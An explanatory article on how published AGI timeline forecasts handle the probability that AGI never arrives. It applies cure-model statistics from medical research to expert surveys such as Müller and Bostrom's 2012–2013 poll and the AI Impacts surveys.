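# The probability that AGI never arrives, and how published timeline distributions handle it

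## How a date forecast becomes a curve, and what "never" does to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across most kinds of work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. Some surveys use a stricter definition and ask about machines that beat people at every task. Researchers have been asking when such systems will exist since at least 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 computer scientists, cited in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Today the answers come from surveys, forecasting websites and models of computing power, and people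 in the field call them "timelines".

The public usually hears an AGI forecast as a single date, normally the median, which is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-power models in the 2030s, and that of the most recent large survey of AI researchers at 2047. The median comes from a curve showing the probability that AGI will have arrived by any given year, and most of these curves eventually climb to 100%. They leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives, either because nobody can build it or because something stops the attempt. The effect of this omission on the dates is largely a matter of arithmetic, most of which medical statisticians worked out decades ago to account for patients who never relapse.

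### From a few points to a curve

Forecasters usually state individual points, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, rather than draw a full curve. A survey can ask for either the years or the probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It gave half of them three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, and gave the other half three spans of years and asked for the probabilities.

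Either way, the points lie on a cumulative curve, F(t), which is the probability that the event has happened by time t. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The last date with a stated probability is the forecast's horizon, H, and the remaining probability, 1 − F(H), is the residual. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2100 and no probabilities for later dates, the horizon is 2100 and the residual is 30%. That 30% includes both the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 and the chance that it never arrives.

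Analysts then have to fill in the curve between the points and after them. They usually choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers (parameters) and have a computer find the values that bring the curve closest to the points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives two practical reasons for fitting a full curve. It lets analysts compare surveys that asked about different years, and it lets them merge the answers to the two forms of the question. But the curve also adds assumptions that nobody stated, because respondents only typed in numbers and never saw the curves that analysts later drew for them. A formula with two parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three, so the curve may also miss the numbers that the respondent typed.

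One common choice is the gamma distribution, which Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's answers. Its density, the probability per year at time t, is

g(t) = t^(a−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(a) · θ^a),

where t counts years from now, the shape a sets the form of the curve and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total come out at 1. Adding up the density from zero to t gives the cumulative curve G(t). When a = 1 the formula shrinks to the exponential distribution, G(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), in which the event is equally likely to strike in any year that it has not struck yet.

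The lognormal distribution starts from the logarithm of the waiting time and lets that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its cumulative curve is

G(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. The median is e^μ years. Errors in a lognormal work by multiplication, so that taking at most half the median time is exactly as likely as taking at least twice the median time. This gives the curve a long tail of late dates, and a larger σ makes it longer.

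Both are proper distributions, so G(t) approaches 100% as t grows, whatever the parameters. In the gamma, dividing by Γ(a) ensures this. In the lognormal, Φ approaches 1 because ln t grows without limit. An analyst can choose parameters that delay the last tenth of the probability by centuries, but that tenth is still probability that AGI eventually arrives.

A curve leaves room for "never" only if its hazard adds up to a finite total over all future time. The hazard is the chance per year that the event happens at a given moment, given that it has not happened yet. If Λ(t) is the hazard added up from today to time t, the probability that the event has happened by then is F(t) = 1 − e^(−Λ(t)), which approaches 100% only if Λ grows without limit. In a gamma distribution, the hazard settles at 1/θ per year, so the total keeps growing. In a lognormal, the hazard eventually falls towards zero,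 but slowly enough that the total also grows without limit.

### Two formulas that leave room

The simplest repair is to multiply a proper distribution by a constant:

F(t) = π · G(t).

Here π is the ever probability, the chance that the event ever happens, and 1 − π is the never probability. G describes when the event happens, if it does. With π = 0.8 and a gamma distribution for G, the curve keeps the gamma's shape but levels off at 80%.

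Statisticians call this a mixture cure model. It comes from cancer research, where Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952) treated patients as a mixture of those who would eventually relapse and those whom the treatment had cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses in credit scoring and engineering. The "cure" can be purely statistical. *Estimating and modelling cure in population-based cancer studies* counts patients as cured once their death rate has returned to that of the general population.

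The algebra is the same for AGI as for a clinical trial, but the ever probability, π, has a different meaning. In a trial, π is the share of patients who eventually relapse, which doctors can estimate by following hundreds of them. AGI can arrive only once, if at all, so a forecaster's π is a degree of belief about a single history and can't be estimated by counting cases.

The alternative to a multiplier is a defective distribution, a single formula whose cumulative curve levels off below 100% by itself. A well-known example is the defective Gompertz, which Peres, de Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula*, credit to Cantor and Shuster in 1992:

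F(t) = 1 − exp(−B(1 − e^(−kt))).

The hazard starts at B·k a year and shrinks each year by a fixed proportion set by k. Its total over all time is B, so the curve levels off at 1 − e^(−B), which is 63% for B = 1, 86% for B = 2 and 95% for B = 3.

*No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) describes a family of cure models that grew out of work on cancer cells. The defective Gompertz has the same form, which gives a way to picture B. Suppose a treatment leaves behind a random number of dangerous cells, B on average, each of which takes its own random time to become a tumour. The patient relapses when the first tumour forms. If the number of cells follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent rare events), the chance that a patient has none is e^(−B), and a patient with none never relapses. With workable routes to AGI in place of cells, the same formula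 describes a forecaster who expects B routes on average but allows for the chance that there are none.

Silva Neto, Rue and colleagues (2025), in *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes*, point out that the formula is the ordinary Gompertz distribution with a negative shape parameter. An analyst can therefore fit one formula, and the sign of that parameter determines whether there is a never share. The drawback is that B sets the final level and also affects how quickly the curve gets there. The remedy, found in *A defective cure rate quantile regression model for male breast cancer data* (2021), is to rewrite the defective formula as a mixture. For the Gompertz, π = 1 − e^(−B) and G(t) = F(t)/π, where G is a proper distribution with its own median.

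The hazard of the defective Gompertz can only fall, which Peres and colleagues call an important limitation. This matters for AGI because many forecasters think it is less likely to arrive next year than in some single year a decade from now. A mixture with a gamma or lognormal for G can represent that view, but the defective Gompertz cannot.

### What happens to the median

A curve with a never share has two medians. The conditional median assumes that the event happens, and is the date at which G reaches 0.5. The unconditional median is the date by which the total probability reaches 50%, so it solves π · G(t) = 0.5. Dividing by π gives the conversion rule:

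the unconditional median is the date at which G(t) = 0.5/π.

0.5/π is larger than 0.5 whenever π is below 1, so the unconditional median is later than the conditional one. If π is below 0.5, then 0.5/π is above 1, which G cannot reach, so there is no unconditional median. If π is exactly 0.5, the curve approaches 50% but never reaches it. More generally, the date for probability q is where G reaches q/π, and it exists only if q is smaller than π.

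One example is an exponential curve with a conditional median of 20 years, G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). Half the probability falls in the first 20 years, half of the rest in the next 20, and so on.

| Ever probability π | Level G must reach (0.5/π) | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Probability by year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 20.0 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 3.4 | 23.4 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 3.9 | 28.3 | 70% |
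| 0.45 | 1.11 | 7.3 | none | 39% |

A never share of 10% delays the median by a little over three years, and one of 20% delays it by a little over eight. The date when the curve reaches 10% hardly moves until the never share is very large. The effect is largest at high percentages. With π = 1 the curve reaches 90% after 66 years, and with π = 0.9 or less it never does.

The shape of G has little effect on the unconditional median when π is high. A lognormal with σ = 1 and the same 20-year median as the exponential gives unconditional medians of 23.0 and 27.5 years for π = 0.9 and 0.8. The shape matters much more when π is close to one half. At π = 0.51, the unconditional median is 113 years with the exponential and 157 with the lognormal, because it falls in the far tail of G, after 98% of the conditional probability.

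In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The total probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. The 2050 date is correct, but it assumes that the panelists will agree before 2100, and a newspaper reader would miss that condition.

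Multiplying by π is right only if the published curve is conditional on AGI eventually arriving. A respondent who answers "50% by 2050" to a plain question about AGI has, if the answer is sincere, already allowed for the chance that it never arrives. Scaling that answer down by 10% or 20% would count that chance twice. When the answer is unconditional, adding a probability of "never" leaves the stated median in place and changes only the part of the curve that the analyst filled in.

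### The same points with and without a never share

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI 50% within 20 years and 65% within 40, both unconditional, and says nothing about later dates. A lognormal with a median of 20 years and σ = 1.80 passes through both points, and so does a defective Gompertz with B = 1.43 and k = 0.033. Within the first 40 years, the two curves would be hard to tell apart. At year 10, the lognormal gives 35% and the Gompertz 33%.

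The two curves separate slowly after the horizon. By year 80 the lognormal has reached 78% and the Gompertz 73%. By year 200 the lognormal is at 90%, while the Gompertz has levelled off at 76%. The Gompertz therefore implies a 24% probability that AGI never arrives, and the lognormal implies zero. Nothing the forecaster said favours either curve. The 24% comes from assuming that the hazard, which halves about every 21 years, will keep halving, and the zero comes from choosing a proper distribution, which must eventually approach 100%.

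Without a formula the stated points support only a range. AGI by the horizon is one way for AGI to arrive at some time, so π cannot be smaller than F(H), and as a probability it cannot be larger than 1. Hence

0 ≤ never probability ≤ 1 − F(H).

The residual may belong entirely to dates after H, which makes the never probability zero, or entirely to "never", which makes the never probability equal to the whole residual. For this forecaster the range runs from 0 to 35%. Extra points before the horizon do not narrow the range, because they describe the part of the curve that nobody disputes. Asking a thousand more people the same question would give a more exact value for the average F(H), but would not narrow the range either.

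Medical statisticians face the same limit with real data. A patient who is still well when the study ends may be cured or may relapse the year after, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues write that observation cannot distinguish the two cases. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), a reliable estimate of the cured share therefore requires following patients until nearly everyone who will relapse has done so. Putter and Andersen write that "nothing is known beyond the last time of censoring", that is, after the last patient leaves observation. AGI forecasts have no equivalent of relapses to observe, so trust in a fitted π has to rest on something other than the fit.

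A later horizon narrows the range, provided that F has risen by then. Asking directly about "never" also narrows it. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, report that 41% of the 123 answers were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never". These are shares of respondents, not probabilities given by any one of them. But without the "never" option, the questionnaire would have combined the two groups, and no curve could have separated them afterwards.

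### Why probability is left over

The residual mixes several different beliefs. The most ordinary is that AGI will arrive after the horizon. A forecaster who gives 70% by 2100 may think the remaining 30% falls entirely in the twenty-second century, which leaves zero probability that AGI never arrives.

Another belief is that AGI is impossible, either in principle or for any technology that people could develop. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". The mixture formula fits this belief best. If AGI is impossible, it is impossible in every year, so doubt about whether it is possible lowers the whole curve by the same proportion from the start.

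Work on AGI might also stop because investors lose patience, or because governments agree on a ban and enforce it. Such a stop counts toward the probability of "never" only if it is permanent, which is a strong assumption. A ban that lasts a century and then lapses only postpones AGI. Forecasters who give these reasons for "never" probably often have late arrival in mind.

Finally, a catastrophe could come first. Human extinction would rule AGI out, while a collapse from which civilisation recovers would again only delay it. Statisticians call an event that prevents another one a competing risk, and Putter and Andersen think that many supposed cures are really competing risks. They re-analysed 1,406 patients who had received bone marrow transplants for acute myeloid leukaemia, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model put the cured share at 84% for patients aged 30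 or younger and 87% for older ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggested that age protects against relapse. When they counted deaths without relapse as separate events, they found that many of the "cured" patients had died of something else, and that at any given time the older patients were about twice as likely as the younger ones to die this way.

The distinction between impossibility and catastrophe also affects the median. Suppose the earlier exponential curve, with its median of 20 years, is combined with a 0.3% chance each year of a catastrophe that would end the attempt for good. The probability that AGI arrives first is 92%. If the missing 8% came from impossibility, the conversion rule would move the median to 22.6 years, but with the catastrophe it moves only to 20.8. The catastrophe mostly removes late arrivals, so those that remain come sooner, with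 a conditional median of 18.4 years. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probability of never and on the curve they would expect if AGI were possible and no catastrophe occurred, yet give different medians because they disagree about why AGI might never arrive.

Survey questions often exclude some of these reasons. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues use the same words for one of their two main questions. An earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, from 2011, used the condition "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Such clauses remove catastrophe from the residual but leave impossibility and late arrival in it. The two wordings probably differ on prohibition, because a worldwide ban on AI research is not a global catastrophe, but a respondent could well regard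 it as a major disruption of science.

Grace and colleagues narrow some questions further. For specific tasks, they define "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, and they tell respondents to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to." This excludes the case in which a laboratory could build the system but declines. It still allows for a ban or a loss of funding decades earlier, after which no laboratory would ever be within a year of success. For the broad milestones, they tell respondents only to consider feasibility, not adoption.

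A curve from a question with such a clause describes a hypothetical world, much as Putter and Andersen say of a relapse curve that ignores other deaths. Even if the curve reaches 100%, it gives only the chance of AGI in a future without disruption. Estimating the actual probability requires two more numbers, which the surveys seldom ask for: the chance of a disruption, and the chance of AGI by the same date if one occurs. Suppose a respondent gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 under the clause, a major disruption before then a 10% chance, and AGI by 2100 a 20% chance if that disruption occurs. The overall probability by 2100 is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. The residual, which is the upper limit on the probability of never, rises from 20% to 26%.

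## The Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012–2013: "never" answers left out of the averages

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll of AI experts produced two often-quoted estimates, a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents could also tick "never" instead of naming a year, and 28 of the 170 did so for the 90% date. The paper reports these answers in a table but leaves them out of the averages, so the 2075 date comes only from people who named a year.

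The question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later AI Impacts surveys, which have no "never" box, use the same abbreviation for a stricter milestone. The 549 people invited came from four groups. Replies came from 43 of the 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 of the 111 people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Anyone in two groups answered once but was counted twice, so the 170 responses probably came from slightly fewer people.

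Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each, they could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". A "never" is therefore unlikely to mean a very late date, since a respondent who thought HLMI was a thousand years off could choose 3012. If the form had stopped at 2100, "never" and 3012 would both have ended up in the residual.

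| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | "Never" clicks | Responses with a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 (1.2%) | 168 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 (4.1%) | 163 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 (16.5%) | 142 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that nobody left a question blank. Müller and Bostrom write only that the "never" answers were left out of the "averages". This presumably includes the medians, which appear in the same tables.

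Each row therefore describes a slightly different set of respondents, and the 90% row excludes the most doubtful sixth. The 2075 figure is the median among those who think HLMI is at least 90% likely to arrive eventually, although the abstract presents it as the respondents' median estimate. It differs from a conditional median because nobody asked these respondents to assume that HLMI would arrive.

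### What a click says

A "never" at the 90% question means only that the respondent's ever probability, π, is below 90%. A respondent whose probability of HLMI climbs to 85% and stays there should tick "never", and so should one who thinks HLMI is impossible. The two "never" answers at the 10% question come closest to expressing a belief that HLMI is impossible, but a respondent who gave it a 5% chance would also have had to tick "never" there.

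In the question about research approaches, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" (about 30 responses), but this is a poor measure of how many respondents thought HLMI impossible. If all of them had meant it literally, there should also have been about 30 clicks on "never" at the 10% question, and there were only two. Perhaps some people took the item to mean that no single method would be enough.

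Some respondents explained their answers in comments that the organisers published online as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. J. Mark Bishop wrote that the definition forced him to answer "never", because he could not seriously envisage an algorithm with the overall understanding needed to combine many professions. He still allowed that machines might match people in narrow professional domains, so his "never" depends heavily on the words "most human professions". Benjamin Kuipers, whose doubt was milder, compared AI with David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel's theorem had revealed an obstacle that few had expected. Someone with that view could think HLMI likely without giving it a 90% chance by any date.

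Tom Ziemke complained that the question about research approaches had no separate options for people who doubt that HLMI will ever come and people who are convinced it won't. The date question partly separates them, because it has a "never" box at each of three probability levels.

### The medians with "never" counted

Müller and Bostrom do not give medians that include the "never" answers. The following calculation, which is not theirs, treats "never" as later than any year. The median of the 170 responses to the 90% question then lies between the 85th and the 86th. Only 142 responses gave a year, so the median falls at the 60th percentile of those years instead of the 50th.

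The published median and mean allow a rough estimate of the year. A lognormal distribution of waiting times from 2013, with a median of 62 years and a mean of 170, has a standard deviation of about 430 years. The paper reports 396, so the shape seems about right. The distribution's 60th percentile falls in 2102. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the estimate can't be more exact than "around 2100", which is still some 25 years later than the published median of 2075.

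Counting seven "never" answers hardly changes the 50% date. The median moves to the 52nd percentile of the years given, which is 2042 by the same method. If enough people answered exactly 2040, the median may not move at all.

The means can't be corrected this way, because "never" has no number to average. The published 90% mean of 2183 also depends a good deal on a few extreme answers and on the last year the menu offered, since one person choosing 5000 instead of a typical date adds about 20 years to it.

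### How much probability of "never" the clicks imply

The clicks also limit what the average probability of "never" could be, again by a calculation that is not in the paper. The calculation assumes that anyone who ticked "never" at 10% also ticked it at 50% and 90%, and that anyone who ticked it at 50% also ticked it at 90%. A consistent respondent must answer this way, since a probability that never reaches 10% can't reach 50% either. The responses then fall into four groups.

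| "Never" ticked at | Responses | Ever probability π | Never probability 1 − π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | below 10% | 90% to 100% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 10% to 50% | 50% to 90% |
| 90% only | 21 | 50% to 90% | 10% to 50% |
| nowhere | 142 | 90% or more | 0% to 10% |

Taking the lowest value for every group gives an average never probability of

(2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 21 × 0.1) / 170 = 3.8%,

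and taking the highest gives

(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 21 × 0.5 + 142 × 0.1) / 170 = 18.4%.

The average probability respondents gave that HLMI never arrives was therefore between about 4% and 18%, assuming no major disruption of science. Using the midpoint of every range gives 11%, but the answers provide no reason to choose the midpoint over other values.

Nearly half of the upper limit comes from the 142 responses with no "never". Someone who names a year for a 90% chance could still assign up to 10% to "never". If a fourth question had asked for the year of a 99% chance, and all 142 had named one, the upper limit would have dropped to about 11%.

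### Who did not answer

These limits apply only to the people who replied, and Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would be less inclined to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the Thessaloniki group and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave dates earlier than that group's mean and median, and the Thessaloniki participant gave dates earlier than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom concluded, while cautioning that the sample was tiny, that they had found no support for the worry. But 25 of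 the 28 still did not answer, and people who find the question silly are probably the hardest to persuade to answer it.

The make-up of the sample also matters. Participants in the Oxford conferences supplied 42% of the responses, and the paper describes them as committed to the pursuit of general AI. The paper gives only totals for "never", so it is unclear how many of the 28 clicks came from them and how many from the most-cited authors.

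That gap carried over into later summaries. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged the most-cited authors to be the best sample in any survey so far. His table repeats their medians, means and standard deviations but has no line for "never". AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a group that collects evidence on AI timelines, gives the median dates but also omits the "never" box.

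### The smaller survey of 2011

Bostrom had used a "never" option before and had taken more care over what it meant. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. They asked for the same three dates and invited people to write "never" if they believed the milestone would never be reached.

Müller and Bostrom start their write-up with the "never" answers. They report that two responses "implied the impossibility of ever achieving HLMI" and that three implied an eventual probability between 50% and 90%. Their interpretation of the three is correct. Their interpretation of the two goes slightly too far if it rests on a "never" at the 10% question, because that answer also fits a chance below 10%.

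The same method gives an average probability of "never" between 6% and 19% for this group, close to the range for the larger poll. The two samples are not independent evidence, though, because both drew on people who attended conferences about advanced AI in Oxford.

Sandberg and Bostrom give dates for "the remaining responses", with medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. If they dropped all five doubters, putting them back would raise the 90% median to somewhere between 2150 and the upper quartile, 2250. Respondents could write in any year, and at least one distinguished "extremely late" from "never" by giving the year 10,000 as the 90% date.

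### Why a vote for "never" is not a probability

At first sight, voters at the 2006 AI@50 conference seem far more pessimistic than respondents to either survey. Asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "never", and only 23 of the 123 voters chose a date within 50 years.

But each voter could press only one button. Suppose a voter gives "never" 30%, "more than 50 years" 25%, and the three earlier options 20%, 15% and 10%. If she picks the option she thinks most likely, she votes "never", although she thinks AGI is 70% likely to arrive. By the same rule, a colleague who gives "never" 40% and "more than 50 years" 45% votes for "more than 50 years", and the count doesn't include his 40% for "never".

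If everyone voted for the option they thought most likely, "never" voters could have given "never" a probability as low as 20%, since the largest of five shares can't be smaller than that, and the other voters could have given it up to 50%. The average probability of "never" across the room could then have been anywhere from 8% to 70%. Some people may instead have voted for the option that contained their median date, choosing "never" only if they thought it at least 50% likely. If everyone did that, the lower limit would rise to 20% and the upper limit would stay at 70%. Either way, the average can't be estimated at all closely from the 41%. Three "never" boxes tied to stated probabilities narrowed the range much more with a similar number of people.

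The share of "never" answers also depended on the wording of the question. On the same day, 21% of 89 voters said that people would never understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% of 110 said the same about the brain's architecture. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that the higher figure for "every aspect of human intelligence" may partly reflect doubts about consciousness, and his point that many of the voters were probably students.

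The share of "never" answers also varies with who is asked. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* describes a poll of 60 participants at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, who could define AGI as they liked and had "never" as one of five options. Nearly 90% expected AGI before 2100, so at most slightly more than 10% chose "never". In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and 25% of the 80 who answered chose "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. If each fellow chose the likeliest of the form's four options, the average probability they gave to "never" could have been as low as 6% or as high as 62%. A survey can avoid this uncertainty by asking each person for the probability directly.

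## The AI Impacts surveys: gamma curves that must reach 100%

The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers have no "never" option. Respondents who think machines will never do all human work have to type "never" into a field meant for a number, or enter 0% for every date. The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each respondent's answers. Every gamma curve reaches 100%, so even these respondents are assigned a curve on which machines eventually do all human work.

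Three waves have published results, and they asked nearly identical questions about two milestones. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL when the same is true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues list these dates for a 10% and a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI 10% | HLMI 50% | FAOL 10% | FAOL 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
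| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The last row shows what researchers thought in October 2023. It may be out of date, since the HLMI median had moved 13 years in just over a year before then. A fourth wave of the survey went out in 2024. AI Impacts wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it had posted none on its blog by May 2026.

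### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent a set of questions in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the fixed-years form, they gave the probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period in the fixed-years form was 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in the first survey that Grace and colleagues kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.

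Either form yields three pairs of a year t and a probability p. For each respondent, the analysts looked for the gamma curve G that makes the sum of squared errors,

(p₁ − G(t₁))² + (p₂ − G(t₂))² + (p₃ − G(t₃))²,

as small as possible. Then they averaged the curves. The pooled probability for 2060, say, is the mean of what all the individual curves give for 2060, and the published median is the year in which this average crosses 50%. An average of curves that all reach 100% must reach 100% as well.

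The fitted curve can extend far beyond the answers a respondent gave. In the fixed-years form of the FAOL question, the median answers in 2023 were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Suppose one person gave these three answers. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years comes within about half a percentage point of each. It also gives a 50% chance within 158 years and a 99% chance within about 620, although the person's highest answer was 10%. A curve that levels off at 30% would fit the three answers just as well.

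### What became of "never" and of 0%

Grace and colleagues explain in the journal version of their paper that in 2023 the team kept answers such as "never" and "infinity" but replaced each with 100,000,000 years. In 2022 the team had instead used the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. They report that the 2023 results were insensitive to the size of the replacement. This is plausible because an arrival in ten million years looks the same as one in a hundred million on a chart that ends in 2200. But both numbers treat "never" as an eventual arrival, so varying the number doesn't show how the results would change if some probability were assigned to no arrival.

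When a respondent answers "never" only at the 90% level, the fit effectively ignores the hundred million years substituted for that answer. Suppose someone gives FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years and 50% within 200, and writes "never" for 90%. This person's probability that FAOL ever happens is between 50% and 90%. The least-squares gamma curve, with a shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 170 years, passes through the first two points. At a hundred million years it gives practically 100% instead of 90%, which adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. The curve reaches 90% after about 530 years and 99% after about 950.

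A strong sceptic might give 100 years for the 10% chance of full automation and answer "never" for both 50% and 90%. The exact least-squares fit to those answers is a gamma distribution with a shape parameter near 0.14, which puts about 5% of its probability in the first year. If the fitting program finds that solution, the survey counts that 5% as part of the sceptic's forecast.

Few people wrote "never", though, and their number can be estimated from the means of the raw answers, which Adamczewski lists. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the mean is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50. About 857 people answered this form of the question (half of 1,714), so each replaced "never" adds about 117,000 years to the mean. The listed mean therefore leaves room for about four of them, or half a percent of the group. For a 50% chance, the mean is only 1,310 years, so nobody can have written "never".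 For FAOL, the same arithmetic suggests about two, three and four people at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, out of some 387. These counts assume that the means include the replaced answers, which the size of the means strongly suggests. The counts could be slightly too high if a few respondents typed enormous numbers themselves.

In the Müller and Bostrom poll, by contrast, 16.5% ticked "never" at the 90% level, for an easier milestone. Ten years of progress in AI probably explains part of the drop, and the samples differ too. But having a box labelled "never" very likely makes a difference as well. Without one, respondents have to think of writing a word in a field meant for a number, and it is easier to type a large number.

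Some doubters may also have left the field blank. Across all the milestone questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded 568 of 17,793 answers as incomplete and another 95 with no numeric year (answers equivalent to "never" were exempt from that rule). Most of the excluded answers presumably came from people in a hurry, but a respondent who filled in the 10% and 50% dates and saw no sensible entry for 90% would look the same.

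In the fixed-years form, respondents would naturally express "never" as 0%, and the numbers here are larger. Adamczewski reports that the 15th percentile of the answers for FAOL within 50 years was 0%, so at least 15% of that group, nearly 60 people, gave that answer. They must also have given 0% for 10 and 20 years, because the team removed answers in which the probability fell over time. None of the paper's exclusion rules would remove an answer of three zeros, so these answers presumably stayed in.

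Three zeros barely constrain a least-squares fit. A gamma curve that rises entirely around 2150 fits them almost perfectly, and so does one that rises a million years from now. The program's result depends on where it starts searching and when it stops. The respondents may have meant "never" or "in about a century". The choice of curve hardly affects pooled probabilities within 50 years, since any good fit gives close to zero, but it greatly affects them after that.

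Doubters could also have declined to take part, as Müller and Bostrom feared with their own poll. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, which should have reduced the problem. AI Impacts reports that, in a tiny informal poll, something like 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, but it doubts the true figure is that high. Still, 85% of the people contacted did not take part.

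### The form of the question sets the residual

The two forms of the question also lead to different dates. Grace and colleagues report that, for HLMI, the 2023 respondents who saw fixed years reached a 50% chance after 34 years, while those who saw fixed probabilities reached it after 17. They found the same pattern in the earlier surveys, do not know which form is more accurate, and give the two equal weight.

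The middle answers from Adamczewski show where the two halves part ways.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: probability at each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70, 100 | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20, 10% at 50 |

On HLMI, the two halves' raw answers clearly disagree, with one giving a 50% chance at 20 years and the other 30%. On FAOL, they nearly agree over the period covered by the fixed-years questions, with one giving a 10% chance after 40 years and the other after 50. Only the half that wasn't asked the fixed-years questions gave answers beyond that period. Its median answer for a 50% chance is 70 years, while the gamma curve through the other half's median answers reaches 50% at 158 years. Much of the gap between the two halves on FAOL may therefore come from the curve, although the comparison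 is rough because a set of median answers may not match any one respondent's views.

The form of the question also limits how much probability an answer can leave for "never". Anyone who names a year for a 90% chance leaves exactly 10% for later years and never combined. In the fixed-years form, the mean answers leave 45% for HLMI after 40 years and 75% for FAOL after 50. Researchers from the same population were randomly split between the two forms, yet their average probability that HLMI never arrives could be up to about 10% under one form and up to 45% under the other. The lower limit is not better evidence of confidence that HLMI will arrive, because those respondents were asked for a 90% date and nearly all of them gave one.

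### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and criticised the use of gamma curves. His first objection is that a curve with only two parameters usually misses one of the three points, so it departs from respondents' answers even at the dates those answers covered. He also notes that the earlier papers never justified choosing the gamma, and that he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of curves here.

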